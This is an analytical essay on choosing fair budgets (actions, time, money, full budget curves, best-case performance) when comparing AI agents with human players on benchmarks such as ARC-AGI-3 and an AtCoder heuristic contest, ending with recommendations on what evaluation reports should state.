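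Repeated attempts help even a player who learns nothing, simply because one of them may turn out well. To find out whether someone is learning, we need to know how much luck alone would add. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same range of scores, and one player has m attempts while another has n. The best of all m + n attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins with probability

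m / (m + n)

A player with twice as many attempts as their opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the time. Doubling the attempts should help more if the player learns from earlier ones, and less if the player keeps repeating the same ideas.

AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a 2022 programming contest, allows this kind of comparison over a much longer period. Contestants had two weeks to write a program that draws rectangles on a grid for points, and could keep submitting improved versions. The best possible score is unknown. Coding agents were not yet widely available, so the human results don't include help from them. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the same problem in five 24-hour runs, receiving scores for their submissions during each run.

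The agents improved quickly for a few hours and then leveled off, and by the end of the day they were gaining less than they would have from independent attempts. The top human contestants improved more slowly at first but kept improving for days. They gained more than luck alone would explain and passed the agents by a wide margin. A one-day limit on both sides would have made the agents look better relative to the humans, much as a 12-hour limit would have on PaperBench.

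This comparison favors the people in two ways. The human curves cover the top 10 and top 50 finishers, which selects for contestants who did well late in the contest. The agents also had 24 hours while the people had two weeks, so the size of the final gap depends on whether the agents would have stayed near their plateau with more time. Stronger models have come out since, and the comparison covers only one problem.

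*EdgeBench* found that agents that kept working with their accumulated experience did better than agents that restarted from scratch, so they were learning something during a run. This is some evidence in the other direction from the contest result, but the two are compatible if agents learn quickly at first and then run out of new ideas.

In METR's training-speed contest, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, but most were different combinations of the same few settings. The human contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours on a single record before seeing any sign of success. If METR had stopped that person after 15 hours, it would have recorded no progress, while an agent that tried the easy improvements first would already have made some. On work like this, a tight time limit favors the agent even if both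 sides get the same limit.

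## Which budget makes a comparison with humans fair?

People compare models with humans for different reasons, and a budget that suits one reason can be wrong for another. A researcher may want to know how quickly a model learns something new. An employer wants to know whether it can do a job for less than a person costs, and a safety tester wants to know the most it could do. There are five main views on which budget is fair, and much of the disagreement between them comes from these different purposes.

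### Equal actions

The argument for counting actions is that experience of a task is the scarce resource. *ARC-AGI-3* lists several things a test could measure, including time, computation, the number of situations a player sees and the risks it takes. It uses one number to stand for them all, the number of actions a player needs to finish a game the first time they play it. Fewer actions mean fewer chances to get hurt or lose progress, and actions can be counted for both people and machines.

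Critics can object that this rule doesn't count private computation, and that a model can do far more of it than a person can. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that could run code, Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with the real game. With programs like these, a model can search through many plans before it makes a real move, while a person has to do this kind of search in their head. The code-writing agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also searches before it moves, and in its second full run it used a median of 0.68 times the human action count on the levels it cleared.

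The reply is that a search only helps once the model knows the rules, which it has to learn by playing. A program built on the wrong rules produces plans that fail in the real game, and each failure uses up actions. ARC Prize also treats results with code as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

This reply works well if the question is how efficiently a system learns from experience. That question matters most when actions must be limited, as with a robot that can break things or a laboratory with few samples. The reply works less well as a defense of using action counts for every comparison, because they leave out computation. A model can take fewer actions than people while using far more computation.

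### Equal conditions

Another approach is to give people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes doing this for ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Each system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

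Small differences in test conditions can decide whether humans or models do better. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at handling grammar in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had none. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

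Burnell and colleagues don't include equal time in their list of equal conditions. They propose measuring response speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This seems right, since even the same model can do different amounts of work in an hour. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that Astra ran about 3.7 times as fast in the Provider Adapter as in the Standard harness, so a limit of 20 minutes per game would have been much tighter in the Standard harness.

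Human studies don't offer a natural time limit either. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on several sets of games, takes its human scores from earlier studies of those games. Participants had up to 30 minutes per game on ARC-AGI-3 but only two minutes in the AI GameStore study. People also benefit less than models from long limits because they get tired. As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, researchers can run an algorithm through the same trials many times without worrying about fatigue.

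Equal time is still the right rule when speed is part of the task. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard soon enough to avoid it. Giving the car's software extra time to make up for slow hardware would make no sense. For most other tasks, evaluators can report each side's time alongside its score.

The same tool can help an AI system much more than it helps people. Burnell and colleagues want people to have any tool the AI system is expected to use, which on ARC-AGI-3 could mean a Python interpreter. But few people in a representative sample could write a maze solver in 20 minutes, so the interpreter would probably raise the human score very little, while taking it away from a code-writing agent could lower the agent's score a lot. They acknowledge part of this problem, and suggest deciding for each test which tools would prevent it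 from measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, a test of memory for historical events doesn't test memory if the system can search the web.

Equal conditions are most useful for finding where a system is stronger or weaker than people. An employer can't use them to determine whether software could replace a worker, because workers don't have to use the same tools as the software.

### Equal money

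For an employer, the natural budget is money. It covers thinking, retries and code as well as actions, and both a person's working day and a model's tokens already have prices. METR used the same idea when it tried to find the budget at which people and agents perform equally well.

But model prices fall, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, and wages vary, so a comparison in dollars may soon be out of date or not apply to another employer. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the comparison depends on the price assigned to human work.

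At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline but cost about 25 times as much per game. ARC Prize puts Astra's cost for the 55 semi-private games at $17,332, or about $315 per game. People received $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games, which comes to $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

These figures don't all cover the same games. The $17,332 is for the semi-private set. The $12.78 is an average over testing sessions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people tried 414 candidate games in those sessions and that only 135 of them made it into the benchmark. ARC Prize doesn't say whether the 51.7% is for the semi-private games, the public ones or both. The comparison therefore shows only roughly how far apart the two sides are.

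Attempting a game is also different from solving it. Astra scored 98.6%, so it must have finished nearly every game, while people solved the game in only 145 of the 342 public-game plays that ARC Prize recorded. At that rate, each solved game takes about 2.4 attempts and costs about $35, including the $5 bonus.

The number of games per session is uncertain. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an average of nine, but it also reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or about six each. ARC Prize excluded very short plays, which may explain part of the difference. The base fee also varied, from $115 to $140.

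| How to price the human side | Human cost per game | Astra's $315 compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| $115 fee, nine games per session | $12.78 per attempt | 25 times as much |
| The same, but per game solved, with the bonus | $35 | 9 times |
| $130 fee, six games per session, per game solved, with the bonus | $57 | 6 times |
| $15 an hour, nine games in 90 minutes | $2.50 per attempt | 126 times |
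| Electricity to power a brain | $0.00067 per attempt | 470,000 times |

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) paid the $15 wage to people they recruited online to judge test questions for *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. ARC Prize's fee works out to more, about $77 an hour, probably because people had to travel to a testing center in San Francisco.

ARC Prize estimated the electricity figure itself, and suggests that energy is a closer match for a model's costs than a participation fee, which mostly pays for people's time and willingness to take part. But this compares the running cost of a brain with the retail price of a model, which also has to cover chips, staff and possibly profit. The figure could be useful to a biologist, but an employer would have to pay a person more than that.

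An employer who needed these games solved would have paid less by hiring people in every row of the table. The rows that count solved games are the most relevant, because an employer pays for finished work. The order could change quickly. If Astra's price fell by 80%, as o3's did, a game would cost about $63, close to the highest estimate for people. On Jaffe and Sherburn's AI research tasks, the model was already much cheaper than the experts.

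Equalizing the money would also change how many attempts each side gets. Spending $315 on people would pay for about 23 first attempts at a game like bp35, which only 2 of 14 people finished. If that is the true success rate, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 23 would finish. An evaluator could then compare Astra with the most efficient finisher instead of the median one, which would reduce Astra's lead in actions. If Astra's budget were instead cut to $12.78, which is 4% of what it spent on an average game, it would probably run out of money on an early level.

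Evaluators can keep results in dollars useful for longer by also reporting tokens, hours and the date. Readers can then recalculate the cost with current prices for the model's tokens and a local wage for the person's hours.

### The whole budget curve

Evaluators can avoid choosing one budget by reporting scores at many budgets, up to the point where the score levels off. Kapoor and colleagues wanted plots of accuracy against cost for this reason, and McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI plotted scores against tokens. Readers can then find the score for their own budget, whether it is $5 or $500 per task. Safety testers can also see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested, in which case that score understates what the system could do.

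A curve still needs a unit on its horizontal axis, so it doesn't end the argument about actions, time and money. Cost is the more practical objection. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of its two harnesses, and those twelve runs cost about $358,500. Even this is not a budget curve. In both harnesses, maximum effort was the cheapest setting and no extra reasoning was the most expensive:

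| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: cost and score | Provider Adapter: cost and score |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $26,098, 62.7% | $17,332, 98.6% |
| Medium | $48,090, 38.6% | $19,285, 98.4% |
| None | $49,791, 35.2% | $23,457, 96.7% |

Low effort settings are a likelier explanation than high spending for Astra's lower scores at higher cost. A model that thinks less before each move makes more moves, and each one requires another paid model call. A budget curve should vary only how much the model may spend, but effort settings change how it works. Evaluators can get such a curve more cheaply by replaying finished runs, as the security-agent study *Beyond Success Rate* did.

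Curves of human performance against time limit are rare, partly because people remember a game they have already played. An evaluator can restart a model with no memory of the game and give it 10 minutes, then 20, then 30. With people, each new limit requires new participants, unless the evaluator works out scores at the shorter limits from records of longer attempts.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the median successful human attempt took 8.1 minutes. If people had played the same way under an 8.1-minute limit, about half of their successes would have been lost. The 342 public recordings would also let anyone plot, for each game, how human success rises with the number of actions allowed.

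Collecting new human data is relatively inexpensive for short games. At $12.78 per attempt, ten new players for each of the 55 semi-private games would cost about $7,000 in fees, less than half the cost of Astra's cheapest run. This excludes bonuses, staff and the testing center. A single expert's attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, however, cost more than $9,000 on average. For long tasks like these, it makes more sense to record a person's progress during one long attempt, as Starace and colleagues did with PaperBench.

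### Each side at its best

The last answer comes from cognitive science, which distinguishes competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

His example is that babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists stage a puppet show in which an object floats in midair, babies stare at it for longer, as if surprised. Babies seem to know about falling, but their poor motor control hides it, so a test that required steady hands would measure their motor control instead of their knowledge.

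A budget can hide competence in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists context length and output limits among the factors that can affect a language model's performance. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars. After a few rounds of processing it preferred "jars", but the same model, given the same sentence and more rounds, preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that failing with a small allowance of thinking tokens isn't reliable evidence that a model lacks an ability.

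It's tempting to summarize this as letting each side show its best, but Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fair, and only one of them is close to that:

- **Limit the machine like a person.** Researchers passed images through a model of the human retina before an image classifier saw them. Altered images that still fooled the classifier then tended to fool people too.
- **Limit the person like a machine.** Classifiers had confidently labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
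- **Fit the task to each side.** People recognize a small piece of an image until it shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Machines seemed to lack this sharp drop, but they showed it too when researchers chose the pieces to suit the machine.

The first approach would give a model the 30 minutes that people had on ARC-AGI-3, and the second would stop people at five times the baseline action count. The third would give each side the budget at which its own score levels off. All three can be fair in Firestone's sense, though they could easily produce different winners.

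Ying and colleagues also cite Firestone's distinction, but they mostly ask whether machines are human-like, meaning that they make similar mistakes to humans and are unsure about similar things. They separate this from being human-level. They also write that their advice may not apply in the same way to benchmarks such as ARC-AGI. Their work is therefore a poor basis for choosing a budget for such benchmarks.

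A budget chosen to let a system perform its best has no obvious upper limit. AlphaCode's accuracy on programming contests kept rising with more retries, up to a million, so a defender of almost any system could blame a failure on too small a budget. The distinction between performance and competence would be useless if no result could count against a system.

Firestone argues that removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more plausible that chimpanzees lack the ability. A flat budget curve can provide similar evidence about a model. If more tokens, more turns and a better harness all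 fail to raise its score, the budget is no longer a good explanation for the low score.

Success by brute force doesn't have to count as competence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a system that looks up memorized sums can't really add, because competence requires a method that also works on new cases. An agent that needs a million guesses to produce a program that passes its tests may lack competence in the same sense, though the program might still be useful to an employer.

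Millière and Rathkopf also offer a way to tell when a limit is unfair. They count a demand as an obstacle if it lowers performance and is independent of the ability the researcher wants to measure. ARC-AGI-3's cap of five times the human action count is an obstacle if the question is whether a model can work out the rules of a game at all. But if the question is how quickly it works them out, the number of actions is what the researcher wants to measure, so removing all limits on it would undermine the test. Letting each side show its best therefore suits a safety tester, who wants to know the most a system could do, much better than it suits a researcher studying how fast systems learn.

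### What a report should state

Because readers have different questions, evaluators should at least report enough to show how the budget affected the results. Much of this information is already included in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as hacking. For each reporting item, it sets a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

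| What to state | What STREAM already requires |
|---|---|
| Unit and size of the cap | Resource ceilings, such as maximum time or tokens (full credit) |
| Share of runs the cap stopped | No item |
| Human limits | Time allowed and resources available (minimum); how testers motivated people, and how long a typical question took (full credit) |
| Attempts per side | Number of people (minimum); number of model runs, and any important differences between the human and AI tests (full credit) |
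| Score at a second budget | Results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none (minimum); a second budget would be one way to meet this |

The missing item is probably the cheapest to add, because the harness usually knows why each run ended.

Testing a model under a second budget shows the effect of the budget only if nothing else changes. In an example with invented numbers from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 52.6% under standard limits and 63.7% under extended ones. But the first score is the average of five runs and the second is the best of five, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the higher limits.

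AI companies' reporting of these details has needed improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. None fully met the item that includes resource ceilings. That item also covers prompts, tools and other parts of the setup, so a report could fall short on it and still state the ceilings. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and newer ones may be better.

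The full list fits in a short paragraph. Here is one with invented numbers:

*Each agent had one attempt per task and 50 turns. It scored 41%, and the cap stopped 22% of its runs, which scored zero. With 100 turns and no other changes, it scored 52%, and the cap stopped 6%. Forty people had one attempt per task and 30 minutes, with a $5 bonus for each success. They scored 61%, and ran out of time on 5% of attempts.*

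With only the first budget, the agent could have scored anywhere from 41% to 63% without the cap, so it would be unclear whether people or the agent can do more of these tasks. The second budget narrows the range to between 52% and 58%, assuming the agent would work the same way with even more turns. People are therefore ahead by at least three points, and more time could only have raised their score.
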